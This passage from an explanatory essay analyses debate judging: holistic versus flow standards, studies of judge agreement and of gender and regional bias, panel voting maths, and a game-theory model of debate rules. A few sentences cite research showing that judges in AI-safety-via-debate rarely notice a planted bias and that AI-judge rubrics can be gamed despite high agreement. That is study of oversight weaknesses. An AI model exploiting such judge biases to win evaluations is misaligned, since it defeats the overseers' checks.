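Under this rule, the debater who argued better may still lose. The rule as quoted also leaves each judge to decide what counts as too fast, and some judges won't enforce rules of this kind. In *Judge Philosophies*, a collection of statements that judges write for debaters, one judge says of a format called IPDA, "I don't believe in the IPDA rules and I refuse to evaluate your delivery." Even perfect enforcement would only partly solve the problem of unanswered arguments. In the model, halving the speed cuts the number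 of dropped arguments from 32 to 16, but the second speaker still has to leave half of the first speaker's arguments unanswered.

Many judges have dealt with speed by reading along. Debaters now send each other and the judge a written copy of their speeches, and some judges take their notes from that document. Truf, a policy debate coach, thinks the habit spread when tournaments moved online during the pandemic and bad connections made speeches hard to hear. In 1996, Southworth wondered, half seriously, whether debaters would one day stop talking and send their arguments to the judge by computer.

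Truf explains that this is unfair to the other side because, when a speech is unintelligible, opponents don't know whether the judge understood it by reading the document. They can answer only what they heard and risk missing an argument the judge read, or answer the document and waste time on arguments the speaker never made. Some debaters exploit this by leaving an important argument out of the document, hoping that opponents who are reading along will miss it.

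Truf wants judges to state in advance how they take notes and whether they use the document. Debaters would then know what they had to answer, and wouldn't have to guess at mumbled arguments if the judge was only listening. This would take almost no effort, but it wouldn't make debates slower, since a judge could announce that they read the document. Truf also asks debaters to be more forgiving. Young judges are afraid to admit that they missed an argument, because one such decision can damage their reputation among debaters for years. That fear gives them a reason to read along, and would also make it harder to tell a fast, successful team that they couldn't explain its argument back.

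## Overall judgement by trained judges

Judges at the world universities championship compare everything the teams contributed and rank them by how persuasive they were overall, which is called holistic judging. They take notes, but they don't decide the result by counting answered or unanswered arguments. WSDC asks judges of World Schools debates to judge holistically too.

### The ordinary intelligent voter

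Real listeners are persuaded partly because of what they already believe and what kind of speaker they like. To limit this, judges who follow the World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* try to respond as an "ordinary intelligent voter" would. This imaginary person has no opinion on the motion, is open to either side, and sees through fallacies and deception. The voter reads newspapers closely but has no specialist knowledge, and can follow a complicated argument if somebody explains it. Mentioning the Laffer curve without explaining it would therefore not persuade this voter. The voter comes from no particular country, so debaters have to explain local examples even when everybody in the room is local.

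The organisers first compiled the manual for the 2015 championship in Malaysia. According to WUDC, the manual had a major overhaul in 2021, and the newest edition updates it for the 2026 championship in Sofia. The rules on rebuttal, speaker points and panels below date from the 2015 edition.

DebateUP's *Liga universitaria* (2025), the rulebook of a Spanish-language university league, contains an adaptation of the overhauled manual with more detail about what the voter knows. Over the past year, the voter has regularly read the front pages and world news of outlets such as BBC News and El País, but has not memorised them. The voter therefore knows that North Korea tests nuclear weapons, but not how the tests turned out. A debater can mention the tests without explanation but has to support any claim about their results.

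Judges don't have to predict how real voters would react. The 2015 manual acknowledges that few real people, if any, resemble the imaginary voter. It also forbids judges to reward irrational rabble-rousing on the grounds that this voter would have fallen for it. A speech that would produce a large swing at Intelligence Squared could therefore do badly with these judges.

### What makes an argument persuasive

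Under the World Universities Debating Championships rules, an argument persuades through its reasons and through how clearly and forcefully the speaker explains them. Judges give no credit for a beautifully delivered sentence that contains no reason, or for a good reason they can't understand, so speakers gain nothing by talking too fast to follow. Style also includes making the listener see why something matters. Con would do better to describe a patient who can no longer get to dialysis than to say that the ban would "reduce access to healthcare".

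Judges give no credit for the number of arguments, or for how clever or interesting they are, so debaters have much less incentive to add one-sentence arguments such as P4 and P5. But the 2015 edition links an argument's persuasiveness to the *number* of plausible reasons for it. DebateUP's version mentions the reasons but not their number, which seems better because one well-supported reason can be more persuasive than four weak ones.

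A team also has to be persuasive about something its side needs to prove. The 2015 manual gives the example of a debate on whether assassination is a legitimate tool of foreign policy. If both sides agree that assassination breaks international law, the opposition gains nothing by proving that it does. It has to show that breaking the law makes assassination illegitimate. Similarly, if Pro accepted that some residents would find it harder to reach the hospital, Con would have to show that this was a good enough reason to keep the cars.

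Debaters can argue about what makes a policy good, and judges shouldn't assume that the best policy is the one with the best total consequences. This resembles the blank-slate ideal, but judges have more room to compromise. If Con persuaded them that the people with the fewest alternatives matter most, P4 would lose some weight but still count, because a team hardly ever proves its standard beyond doubt.

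### Weak arguments, false claims and failed replies

Judges give a weak argument some credit if the other team leaves it unanswered, unless it is wildly implausible or self-contradictory. Under the World Universities Debating Championships guidance, an unanswered argument with logical gaps is often more persuasive than one the other side has thoroughly rebutted, but less persuasive than a well-reasoned argument that depends on fewer unsupported assumptions. P4 therefore gets some credit because Con didn't answer it, but that doesn't make it a strong argument.

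Some remarks need no answer. In a debate on legalising drugs, the statement that some drugs are less harmful than others gives no reason to legalise any of them. The manual calls such a statement "pre-argumentative". The speaker would have to add something to make it an argument, and the judge mustn't add it for them.

An obviously false claim gives an argument little or no support, because the voter won't believe something that plainly contradicts common knowledge. Judges still can't disregard the argument completely if nobody rebutted it. Opponents can reasonably skip it if it was a minor part of the speech, but should answer it if the team's whole case depends on it. In practice, disregarding an argument is probably little different from giving it almost no weight.

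A false claim can do much more damage when it isn't obviously false. WSDC (2020) gives the example of a team that says Britain produced a million electric cars last year, when one judge, an expert, knows the correct figure is 39,000. If the other side never challenged the claim, the judge can't use that knowledge to reject the argument. Holistic judging therefore protects debaters from absurd claims better than from plausible invented statistics.

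Under World Universities Debating Championships rules, judges credit plausible arguments unless opponents have "successfully rebutted" them, so an argument still counts after a reply that fails to weaken it. A reply counts as rebuttal only if it shows that the argument is wrong, irrelevant, unimportant or otherwise inferior. Debaters don't have to label it as rebuttal, but just mentioning the argument isn't enough. Under the coverage rule, by contrast, Pro's sentence about the bus counts as much as a decisive answer.

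The manual also warns against "penalty judging", in which judges mark a team down automatically for breaking a rule. For example, each speaker should accept at least one point of information, an interruption of up to 15 seconds offered by an opponent. Refusing them all makes judges less confident that the speaker's arguments would survive a challenge, but the team can still come first. If the debate's last speaker makes a new argument, judges ignore it and credit the rest of the speech. By the same reasoning, Con's failure to answer P4 should count against it no more than P4 is worth.

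### Marks in World Schools debates

World Schools judges score each speech in three categories, and rebuttal can affect all three:

| Category | Weight | Range | Average | What matters in a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 40% | 24–32 | 28 | How well the speaker reasons |
| Style | 40% | 24–32 | 28 | How clearly and persuasively the speaker delivers it |
| Strategy | 20% | 12–16 | 14 | Whether the speaker answers the right arguments and spends suitable time on them |
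| Total | 100% | 60–80 | 70 | |

WSDC lets judges use half marks and add or subtract up to two marks for points of information, as long as the total stays between 60 and 80. The short reply speeches at the end receive half the usual marks.

A speaker who answers the right argument badly should do well on strategy and poorly on content. Pro's sentence about the bus is an example, since it at least addresses Con's main argument. To earn the highest content marks, a speaker has to answer the strongest version of the other side's arguments. Making weak arguments also lowers a side's content mark. P4 would stand because Con didn't answer it, but it would still lower Pro's mark. According to other WSDC training slides, a team opposing the motion may rely entirely on rebuttal, though this is risky.

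World Schools judges penalize a team more for ignoring an argument than world universities judges do. WSDC considers it good strategy to spend little time on a weak argument but poor strategy to ignore it, unless the team needs the time for something else. Con would probably lose a mark or so for saying nothing about P4 and P5.

Judges decide who won before they give any marks. Suppose a judge thinks that Con won, but gives its speeches an average of 29 for content, 28 for style and 13.5 for strategy, or 70.5 in total. Pro gets 27, 30 and 14, or 71 in total. The judge then has to revise the marks, because the winning team must have the higher total. So Pro can't win on style marks alone if the judge is sure that Con was more convincing. But Pro's style may have influenced the judge's view of who was more convincing.

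### Speaker points and panels

Judges at the World Universities Debating Championships give each speaker between 50 and 100 points, with an average of 75. They give 75 to 79 to a speaker who makes a genuine effort to engage with the other teams but may miss some important arguments. A speech that gets 90 or more could be among the best of the year.

The order of the four teams by combined speaker points has to match their ranking, with no ties. A team earns three points for coming first, two for second, one for third and none for fourth. Speaker points separate teams that finish the preliminary rounds with equal team points, so one or two speaker points can decide who reaches the knockout rounds.

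Each panel has a chair and usually several other judges. The chair asks the others for a provisional ranking, and then they all discuss their disagreements. They have 15 minutes to settle the ranking and the speaker points, so they should consider voting after about 12. Every judge's vote counts equally, except that the chair breaks ties. Judges mustn't trade one team's position for another's, or adjust the speaker points to console whoever lost the vote.

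Majority voting doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose three judges rank three of the teams A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then two judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which forms a cycle. At least one judge would have to change their mind to break it.

World Schools judges used to decide independently, in panels of three with one vote each (WSDC, 2021). Under the system introduced in WSDC's *Conferral Judging* (2022), judges use their notes to reach an early decision and then confer. Conferring can help a judge who missed an argument, but a confident colleague could also talk a judge out of a correct decision. Conferring also makes a unanimous verdict weaker evidence that the judges would have agreed independently.

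### How a panel might judge the car ban

Many judges would prefer Con. Pro never defended P1, P2 or P3 against Con's answers, so only its arguments about quieter streets and lower repair bills remain to be weighed against Con's argument about access to the hospital. The voter can see why fewer cars would mean less noise, but Pro never explained how much quieter the streets would be or why this matters so much. Con explained who would lose access to the hospital and what would happen to them. Pro's sentence about the bus didn't show that disabled residents could use it. Pro also said that its two arguments outweighed Con's but didn't explain why, and missing treatment seems worse than putting up with noise.

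A reasonable judge could still prefer Pro. Many suburban residents can take a bus, so Pro's reply removes part of Con's argument even if it doesn't help everybody. In its last speech, Con repeated itself instead of explaining why the bus wasn't enough. Con also never said how many people would be unable to reach the hospital, while quieter streets would benefit everyone in the centre every day.

These judges would mainly disagree about how much of C1 survives the reply about the bus. The judge who prefers Con assumes that many disabled residents can't use the bus, and the judge who prefers Pro assumes that most can. Each assumption may look like common knowledge, but neither team stated it, so each judge could fairly accuse the other of completing a team's argument for it.

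Either team could have made the decision easier. Con could have answered P4 and P5 together by saying that nobody should miss hospital treatment for the sake of quieter streets and lower repair bills. Pro would have gained more by explaining how residents could reach the hospital than by making another short argument.

Holistic judging encourages debaters to develop their reasons, compare their arguments with the other side's, and choose which points to answer, but it also gives judges more discretion. A flow judge who votes for Pro can point to two blank spaces in the notes where Con gave no answer, while a holistic judge has to defend an opinion about how much each argument is worth.

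### When the arguments don't meet

A car ban could make streets quieter and the hospital harder to reach, so neither argument refutes the other, and judges have to weigh them. Imagining an ordinary intelligent voter helps much less with this, because judges can't find out how much an imaginary person values quiet. If the debaters don't compare the two effects, holistic judges will probably fall back on their own values, as flow judges do, and attribute them to the voter.

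WSDC tries to reduce this problem by telling judges how to decide which issues matter most. Judges first look at how much time the teams spent on each issue and what the teams agreed was important. If that isn't clear, they consider how the teams weighed the issues. Judges should decide for themselves, as an average reasonable person would, only if the teams did no weighing. In the car-ban debate, the teams spent more time on Con's hospital argument than on P4 or P5, which suggests that it matters more.

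Time spent on an issue is a poor guide to its importance, since a team can talk at length about something trivial. Judges at the World Universities Debating Championships give no credit for time in itself. Under their rules, a one-minute speech could in principle win a debate, although this would be very hard.

The difficulty is greater with four teams, because some of them get little chance to answer each other. The first team in favour of the motion finishes its speeches before the second team against it begins, and can then respond only through points of information, which the speakers can refuse. When judges compare these two teams, they may have to assess how "robust" each one's arguments are, meaning how well they would have stood up to a reply.

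As a last resort, the manual requires a judge to imagine possible objections to test how robust an argument is, although judges normally mustn't rebut arguments for the debaters. Two judges who think of different objections could rank the teams differently, even if both follow the instructions.

### Rules for a reasonable discussion

Judges could instead ask whether each side argued reasonably, without trying to imagine whom it would persuade. The Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed rules for this in their theory of pragma-dialectics, which describes an ideal discussion where people try to resolve a disagreement on its merits. They must defend their claims when asked, withdraw any they fail to defend, respond to what the other person said, and not treat a disputed premise as agreed. Breaking one of these rules is a fallacy, even if the audience likes the result.

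With these rules, judges could check particular moves in the car-ban debate. If Con said clearly that some disabled residents can't use public transport, Pro didn't answer that argument by saying "they can take the bus." Pro also had to support its claim that quieter streets and lower repair bills outweigh access to the hospital. Con should have responded to the reply about the bus instead of just repeating its original argument. Judges could explain each criticism by pointing to the speeches, which is easier than showing what an imaginary voter would have thought.

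However, debaters aren't trying to resolve a disagreement between themselves, and Pro can't withdraw the motion halfway through because Con has made a good point. In an ideal discussion, Con would also either accept that the streets would be quieter or ask Pro to defend the claim, but in a real debate Con may not have time.

Judges would also disagree about whether a debater had broken a rule. If Con mentioned disabled residents only briefly, the reply about the bus might be a fair answer to the rest of its argument. And the rules don't show how to compare different faults. If the side with fewer fallacies won, judges would be returning to penalty judging, and debaters would have a reason to spend their speeches accusing each other of fallacies.

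Pragma-dialectics is probably more useful for checking individual replies than for choosing the winner. It can help a judge explain why Pro's sentence about the bus deserves little credit. But if both sides followed every rule, the judge would still have to decide whether quieter streets were worth a harder journey to hospital.

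## How far judges agree with one another

Two judges who follow the same written standard can still rank the same teams differently. *Comparing experienced judges and lay judges*, Eric Barnes's study of the 2014 HWS Round Robin, measured how much such judges differ. The Round Robin is an invitational tournament for some of the world's best university teams.

Sixteen teams debated in the British Parliamentary format, with four teams in each debate. Each team met every other team once over five rounds, which comprised 20 preliminary debates. Thirteen of the 16 expert judges had already earned a place judging knockout rounds at the world championship.

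Barnes added a second set of panels, drawn from 40 staff, faculty and high-achieving students at the host college who had no experience of competitive debating. In a half-hour briefing, they were told to set aside their own beliefs and ask which team would be most likely to persuade an unbiased, intelligent and well-educated audience. That is close to the standard the experts apply. Every judge, expert or lay, wrote down a ranking before discussing the debate with the panel.

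### Counting pairs of teams

Four teams make six pairs. To compare two rankings, Barnes counted how many of the six pairs they put in a different order. Suppose three judges rank teams A, B, C and D like this:

| Judge | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | A | C | D |
| 3 | A | B | D | C |

Judges 1 and 2 disagree only about A and B, so their rankings differ by 1. Judges 1 and 3 disagree only about C and D, so theirs also differ by 1. Judges 2 and 3 disagree about both pairs, so theirs differ by 2. Barnes added these differences to get the whole panel's disagreement, which here is 4.

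The highest possible total is 12. If three judges aren't unanimous about a pair of teams, one disagrees with the other two, which adds 2 to the total. The number of pairs of teams on which the judges disagree is therefore half the total.

Before discussion, the number of disagreements between judges over the order of two teams averaged 5.9 for expert panels and 6.5 for lay panels. The average expert panel was unanimous about only three of the six pairs of teams. Barnes also generated 100 sets of three random rankings, which averaged 8.9 disagreements. Any two experts on a panel put a given pair of teams in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with 64% for lay judges and 50% for random rankings.

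| Pairs that split the panel | Expert panels | Lay panels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 47% | 28% |
| 3 | 24% | 32% |
| 4 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 or 6 | 18% | 28% |

Two lay panels agreed completely at first, but no expert panel did. Barnes had expected much more agreement among the experts, and concluded that even the most confident judge should be humble about a first impression.

The gap in consistency between experts and lay judges wasn't statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real difference. Barnes's figures imply a margin of error of about two points either way on a gap of 0.6, so experts could be considerably more consistent than lay judges or slightly less consistent.

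### From small differences to different finalists

After discussion, the lay panel and the expert panel in the same room usually reached similar decisions. In 44% of cases, their rankings disagreed on the order of at most one pair, which would happen only 17% of the time with random rankings. In another 28%, they disagreed on two pairs, and they never disagreed on more than four.

Barnes points out that lay and expert panels differed from each other slightly less than individual experts on the same panel did. This comparison favors the panels, because a panel's decision combines three opinions and should vary less than one person's.

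Small differences also add up over a tournament. If the lay panels had decided the results, two of the four finalists would have been different. The leading team would still have come first and the second-placed team would have taken fourth place on a tie-break, but the other two would have finished eighth and ninth. On average, a team's total over five rounds differed by 2.6 points between the two sets of judges, and the average total was 7.5.

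Experts changed their minds more during discussion than lay judges did. Their first rankings differed from their panel's final decision by an average of 1.8 pairs, compared with 1.3 for lay judges, a statistically significant difference. Lay judges may have been more willing to compromise. The experts may have helped one another understand the debate better, or they may have abandoned sound first impressions. We can't tell which, because nobody knows the correct ranking.

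In five rooms, Barnes had enough volunteers for two lay panels, which deliberated separately. Their rankings were identical in two rooms, differed by one pair in two others, and differed by two pairs in the last, an average of 0.8 pairs. In the same rooms, lay and expert panels differed by an average of 1.4 pairs. Lay judges may see debates in a consistent way that differs slightly from the experts' way, but five rooms are too few to be sure. No room had two expert panels, so the study can't show how consistent experts are after discussion.

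The tournament was also unusual because its teams were exceptionally good and its experts probably knew who nearly all the debaters were. The lay judges saw only team codes, so reputation could explain some of the disagreement between the two groups. People who work or study at a college and are told to imagine an unbiased audience may also judge differently from parents at a school tournament or a paying crowd at Intelligence Squared.

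### The advantage of speaking last

In British Parliamentary debate, the opening government team speaks first, for the motion, and the closing opposition team speaks last, against it. Both groups of judges tended to rank closing opposition high and opening government low. Barnes found the same pattern in seven years of results from the tournament and in the 2014 world championship. The pattern was stronger among the lay judges, so it probably doesn't come from habits that experts pick up on the debating circuit.

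These results aren't necessarily mistakes, since closing opposition may give better speeches after hearing everyone else's arguments, while opening government has to set up the debate with nothing to respond to. But a team's rank then partly reflects when it spoke, even if two judges agree perfectly on the ranking.

Judges can also disagree often and still favor one side overall. Across 60 debates in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of AI models was unanimous only 38% of the time, yet the opposition won 72% of the debates.

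### Gender and speaker scores

Emma Pierson's *Men Outspeak Women* (Monash Debating Review, 2013) analyses 35,062 speaker scores from 14 tournaments: the European university championships from 2001 to 2013 and the 2013 world championship. On average, men scored 1.2 points more per round than women. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it could affect which teams reach the knockout rounds.

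The gap was much smaller within mixed teams, where men scored 0.2 points more than their female partners. Women scored 0.6 points above their usual level in debates on gender-related topics. They may have known more about those topics, or judges may have given them more credit for the same arguments.

Experience explains part of the gap between men's and women's scores. Men had attended more previous European championships, and each additional year was associated with about 1.8 more points per round. Pierson estimated that this difference left much of the gap unexplained. But the number of past championships is a crude measure of experience, so experience could explain more of the gap than the estimate suggests.

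Pierson also looked for bias in individual judges by comparing the scores each judge gave women with the scores other judges gave the same women, and did the same for men. No judge showed a significant preference for one gender after Pierson corrected for the number of judges tested. Without the correction, about one judge in five at the European championship and one in six at the world championship did, compared with about one in 20 expected by chance. The 17 judges who attended both championships in 2013 tended to show similar preferences at each.

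This suggests that gender affects some judges' scores, but not that it explains the whole gap. Pierson's test for individual bias would also miss a bias that all judges shared. If every judge took one point off every woman, no judge would differ from the others, so none would look biased. Pierson suggests a controlled experiment in which the speech stays the same and only the speaker's gender changes.

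Studies of win rates also find gaps between men and women. Victory Briefs' *New Evidence on Gender Disparities in Competitive High School Lincoln-Douglas Debate* covers 89 tournaments between 2011 and 2016. Women were about 4 percentage points less likely than men to win a preliminary debate, and a gap of 2.5 to 3 points remained after adjusting for characteristics of the debaters and tournaments. In college policy debate, *Differences in Success and Participation Rates Based on Sex in Academic Debate* (Trice, 2001) found that men were 7% more likely to win an extra debate, and that differences in talent didn't fully explain this. For Public Forum, *Speech & Debate* (2023), an article in the school newspaper The Talon, cites a study of 125,087 debates in which teams of two women were 17.1% less likely to win against teams of two men. None of these figures separates biased judging from the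 other disadvantages women face before they start speaking.

### Judges from the same part of the world

In *Rooting for the Home Team*, Falkenstien studied early knockout rounds at the world championships in Manila and Berlin. Some panels had at least two judges from one team's region, such as Europe or North America, and none from another team's region. The team with judges from its region advanced 64% of the time, and the team without any advanced 20% of the time.

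In 26 match-ups in Berlin between a team with two judges from its region and a team with one, each group advanced exactly half the time, counting only judges whom the organisers had chosen for their experience. If judges voted out of loyalty, the teams with two would presumably have advanced more often. Falkenstien thinks judges unconsciously favour a familiar style, and that this hurts a team most when nobody on the panel will speak up for it.

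Stronger regions might produce both better teams and more judges. Falkenstien replies that low-seeded teams also did better with judges from their own region. Across both championships, such teams advanced 40% of the time with a judge from their region and 25% without one, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Political views may affect panels in a similar way. *The "dirty slate"*, a thesis on parliamentary debate, found signs of political bias in tournament results, though Scott's earlier study of the Nebraska coaches did not.

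### Split panels in American debate

American policy debate has a long record of expert panels whose members vote separately. Five judges decided the final of the National Debate Tournament in each of these years:

| Year | Vote |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 4–1 |
| 2011 | 4–1 |
| 2012 | 3–2 |
| 2013 | 3–2 |

The votes come from the judges' published ballots. In Wake Forest University's *Judges Ballots 2012* (2012), Ryan Galloway calls that year's final one of the closest he had judged. The university's collections for 2009 and 2011 show that even the clearer decisions had a dissenter. One judge in the National Debate Tournament's *2013 final round ballots* (2013) largely blames the split on the teams, which left the judges to work out whether the teams' two approaches could be combined and which remaining risks mattered more. A judge faces the same problem when weighing quieter streets against access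 to a hospital if neither side has compared them.

Four finals are too few to show how often panels split in general, and finals bring together teams of similar strength. At the 2019 tournament, according to NDT Alumni News, the eventual champions won all 24 ballots in their eight preliminary debates, each judged by a panel of three. Judges at a tournament full of mismatches will agree often even if they are poor at telling good teams from slightly better ones. So we can't compare two formats' agreement rates without knowing how evenly matched their teams were.

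The way tournaments assign judges may also affect how often judges agree. At many American tournaments, teams rank the available judges in advance, and organisers try to assign one whom both sides like. Both sides had put the judge in their top tier in 87% of the 2,928 Lincoln-Douglas debates covered by the National Debate Coaches Association's *Some interesting statistics on MJP in LD*, all judged under such a system. Judges whom everyone prefers may think alike, so a panel of them could agree more often than a panel picked at random.

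Lay judges in Public Forum may disagree because they use different criteria. DebateUS's *What do lay judges vote on?* reports that some vote on whether the motion is true, some on who spoke better and some on who debated better. Two judges with different criteria could agree about every speech and still vote for different teams. Discussing the arguments further wouldn't resolve their disagreement unless they first agreed on what they were judging.

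*An examination of debater and judge perceptions in debate* (Weaver, 1977) compared the views of 380 debaters and 95 judges at seven college tournaments. The two groups didn't tend to agree about who had won, how good the speakers were or which criteria mattered.

Researchers could use existing records for a much larger study. *Debate Judge Bias Calculator*, by levshuster, describes software that collects results from Tabroom, a website that many tournaments use, and can count how often a judge votes against the rest of a panel. It gives no results.

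### What three judges can fix

Suppose every debate has a correct winner and each judge picks it with probability p, independently of the other judges. A majority of three is right if all three judges are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. There are three possible judges who could be the one in error, and each case has probability p²(1 − p). So

P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

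If three judges decide independently and each is right 70% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.343 and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five judges, this rises to 83.7%. But a majority is less accurate than a single judge when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

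Panels help with mistakes that judges make independently. If one judge on a three-person panel misses an argument or has an odd theory about how debates should work, the other two can outvote that judge. Some tournaments protect this independence. For example, the rules for a Tufts (2017) tournament had judges on a panel fill out their ballots without conferring.

The formula fails when judges share a weakness. Suppose that in 75 debates out of 100, each of three judges is right 90% of the time. In the other 25, the worse side has a very fluent speaker, and each judge is right 10% of the time. Each judge is right in 70% of debates overall. The majority is right in 97.2% of the ordinary debates but 2.8% of those with the fluent speaker, which makes 73.6% overall.

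| | Judges err independently | Judges share a weakness for fluency |
|---|---|---|
| One judge is right | 70% | 70% |
| Two judges agree | 58% | 82% |
| Majority of three is right | 78.4% | 73.6% |

The judges with the shared weakness agree with one another far more often, but their panels are less accurate. Adding more judges would make these panels even less accurate in debates with the fluent speaker, because the judges who were fooled would outvote the others more often. Overall accuracy could not rise above 75% with a panel of any size.

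Discussion could help if the judges who weren't fooled explained why, but people rarely notice this kind of influence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), researchers built a bias into one side of some debates. Judges alluded to it in only 13 of 194 written explanations, and in eight of those 13 the judge sided with the biased debater anyway.

A better remedy is to choose judges who are likely to make different mistakes. Falkenstien recommends putting an experienced judge from each team's region on the panel where possible. A team with no judge from its region had a 20% chance of advancing against a team with at least two. Adding a less established judge brought by a university raised that chance only to 31%, while adding an experienced independent judge raised it to 50%.

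The same reasoning applies to AI judges. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) had AI models check facts in biographies. Two judges from the same company agreed at about 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, while judges from different companies agreed at 0.32 to 0.57. Two votes from one company's models are therefore weaker evidence than two votes from different companies' models. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) found that a panel of different models was less uneven in its errors than any single judge tested.

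### Agreement on the wrong thing

The debates with the fluent speaker show why high reliability can't establish validity. In those 25 debates, two judges agree 82% of the time, exactly as often as in the ordinary ones, so somebody who saw only the ballots couldn't tell which verdicts to trust. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from Roy and colleagues, who examined written rubrics for AI judges and found that high agreement doesn't mean a score is hard to exploit.

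Barnes's experts disagreed about roughly a third of the pairs of teams before discussion. If each pair had one correct order, their average accuracy was at most about 84%. But if the teams in some pairs were equally good, or their order depended on values about which reasonable people differ, some of the disagreement wasn't error. A 2–1 vote on the car ban, for example, might accurately show that the cases for quieter streets and for hospital access were close.

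Counting rebuttals against a published list of what counts as an argument and a reply would easily remove the disagreement. Con would win the car-ban debate 3–1, and anyone who checked the list would get the same result. The judges would also have agreed unanimously on a 3–1 win for Con if it had replaced its three good answers with false ones.

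## Designing debate rules so that the right side wins: a game-theory model

Judges who count rebuttals from the same list will agree with one another, but we can tell how often they are right only if the debate has a right answer. In *Debates and Decisions*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) invented a simple kind of debate with a right answer to find out which rules would most often lead a listener to it when both debaters care only about winning and there isn't time to hear everything.

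### Five facts and time for two

Suppose five similar cities have closed their centres to private cars, and in each one the ban either worked or failed. The five results matter equally, and each ban was as likely to work as to fail, regardless of the results in the other cities. Pro should win if the ban worked in at least three cities, and Con should win otherwise. Both debaters know all five results, but the listener knows none.

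Debaters can present only evidence for their own side, and they can't lie. Pro can name city 1 only if the ban worked there. The listener has time to hear about only two cities. With time for three, the listener could settle the debate by asking Pro for three successes and seeing whether Pro had them.

P stands for a city that supports Pro and C for a city that supports Con, so PPCCC means the ban worked only in cities 1 and 2. With five cities, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible states. The listener announces in advance who will speak and which arguments will win, and the debaters then choose whatever helps them most. A state counts as one mistake if the wrong side wins, and as half a mistake if the wrong side wins half the time.

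### One speaker

The simplest rule lets only Pro speak and gives it the win if it can name any two successes. Pro then wins whenever it should, but it also wins in the 10 states where the ban worked in exactly two cities. The listener would also make 10 mistakes by asking only about city 1.

If Pro's two cities must have consecutive numbers, there are only five mistakes. Pro wrongly wins the four states in which its only two successes are neighbours, such as PPCCC, and wrongly loses PCPCP.

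The best rule for one speaker puts cities 1, 2 and 3 in one group and cities 4 and 5 in another, and requires Pro to show two successes from the same group. If Pro has three successes, at least two of them must be in the same group, so it always wins when it should. If it has only two, it wrongly wins in four states: PPCCC, PCPCC, CPPCC and CCCPP.

The grouping works because a side with three successes can meet a difficult demand more easily than a side with two, so it need not reflect anything about the cities themselves.

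### Both sides speak

The listener can also hear one argument from each side. If the debaters choose at the same time, the best rule leads to five mistakes, which is worse than hearing only Pro. One such rule arranges the cities in a circle and gives Con the win if its city is next to Pro's. In PPCCC, Con can beat city 1 with city 5, or city 2 with city 3, but it has to guess which city Pro will name, so each side wins half the time. The same happens in nine other states. Each of the ten states counts as half a mistake, for a total of five.

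Con does better if it hears Pro's argument first, and so does the listener. The best rule for speaking in turn leads to only three mistakes:

| Pro names | Con can beat it only with | So Pro is safe if the ban worked in |
|---|---|---|
| City 1 | City 2 | Cities 1 and 2 |
| City 2 | City 3 or city 5 | Cities 2, 3 and 5 |
| City 3 | City 4 | Cities 3 and 4 |
| City 4 | City 2 or city 5 | Cities 2, 4 and 5 |
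| City 5 | City 1 or city 4 | Cities 1, 4 and 5 |

In PCCPP, Pro should win. If Pro names city 1 or 4, Con replies with city 2 and wins. If Pro names city 5, Con needs a failure in city 1 or 4, but the ban worked in both. Pro knows this, so it names city 5 and wins.

Pro should also win in PCPCP, but it can't, because Con can answer city 1 with city 2, and city 3 or city 5 with city 4. The other two mistakes favour Pro, which wins in PPCCC by naming city 1 and in CCPPC by naming city 3. In both cases, the only reply that would beat Pro is a city where the ban worked, so Con can't use it.

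| Rule | Mistakes in 32 states | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pro names any two successes | 10 | 31% |
| Both sides choose at once, best rule | 5 | 16% |
| Pro names two successes, best rule | 4 | 12.5% |
| Pro speaks and Con replies, best rule | 3 | 9% |

Blanchenay (2010), in *Sequential versus simultaneous debates*, suggests that speaking in turn makes it easier for the side with the right answer to corner its opponent. The three remaining mistakes all occur when the evidence splits three to two. This rule never gets a five-to-nothing case wrong, although Glazer and Rubinstein weight every mistake equally and so wouldn't penalise that more heavily.

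No rule of this kind can produce fewer than three mistakes. To win with a given opening argument, Pro needs successes in a set of cities made up of the one it names and every city Con could use to beat it. Naming city 1, for example, requires successes in cities 1 and 2. With five possible openings, there are at most five such sets.

A set of just one city causes at least five mistakes. A set of two causes one, because Pro wins when those are its only successes, but it also lets Pro win three of the ten states in which it has exactly three successes. A set of three causes no mistake but lets Pro win only one of those ten. A rule therefore has to trade one kind of mistake against the other:

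| Sets of two cities | States Pro wrongly wins | States with three successes that Pro can win, at most | States Pro wrongly loses, at least | Total mistakes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 or more | 3 or more | 10 | 0 | 3 |

### What a reply gives away

If the listener only counted arguments, the debaters would tie one to one whenever each had any evidence, which happens in 30 of the 32 states. Breaking those ties with a coin toss would lead to 15 mistakes on average. The best rule reduces this to three, although the listener still hears only two arguments, because the listener can also infer something from what Con chose not to say.

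Suppose Pro names city 1 and Con replies with city 3. Con could have won by naming city 2, so the ban must have worked there too. The ban therefore worked in cities 1 and 2 and failed in city 3, which leaves cities 4 and 5 unknown. Pro has a majority in three of the four possible combinations of results in those two cities, so the listener should be 75% confident in Pro.

If Con replies with city 2 instead, Pro should win in only one of the five states that fit the exchange, so the listener should be 20% confident in Pro. The two replies lead to opposite verdicts even though each proves exactly one failure.

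A listener who reasons this way has no wish to depart from the rule after hearing the debate. But the debaters and the listener could also settle into a worse pattern. Pro might always name the lowest-numbered city where the ban worked, and Con the next city where it failed. In PPCCC, Pro names city 1 and Con names city 3. The listener correctly infers that the ban worked in city 2, then wrongly gives Pro the win by two to one. This pattern leads to seven mistakes, so the number of mistakes depends on which rule everybody expects.

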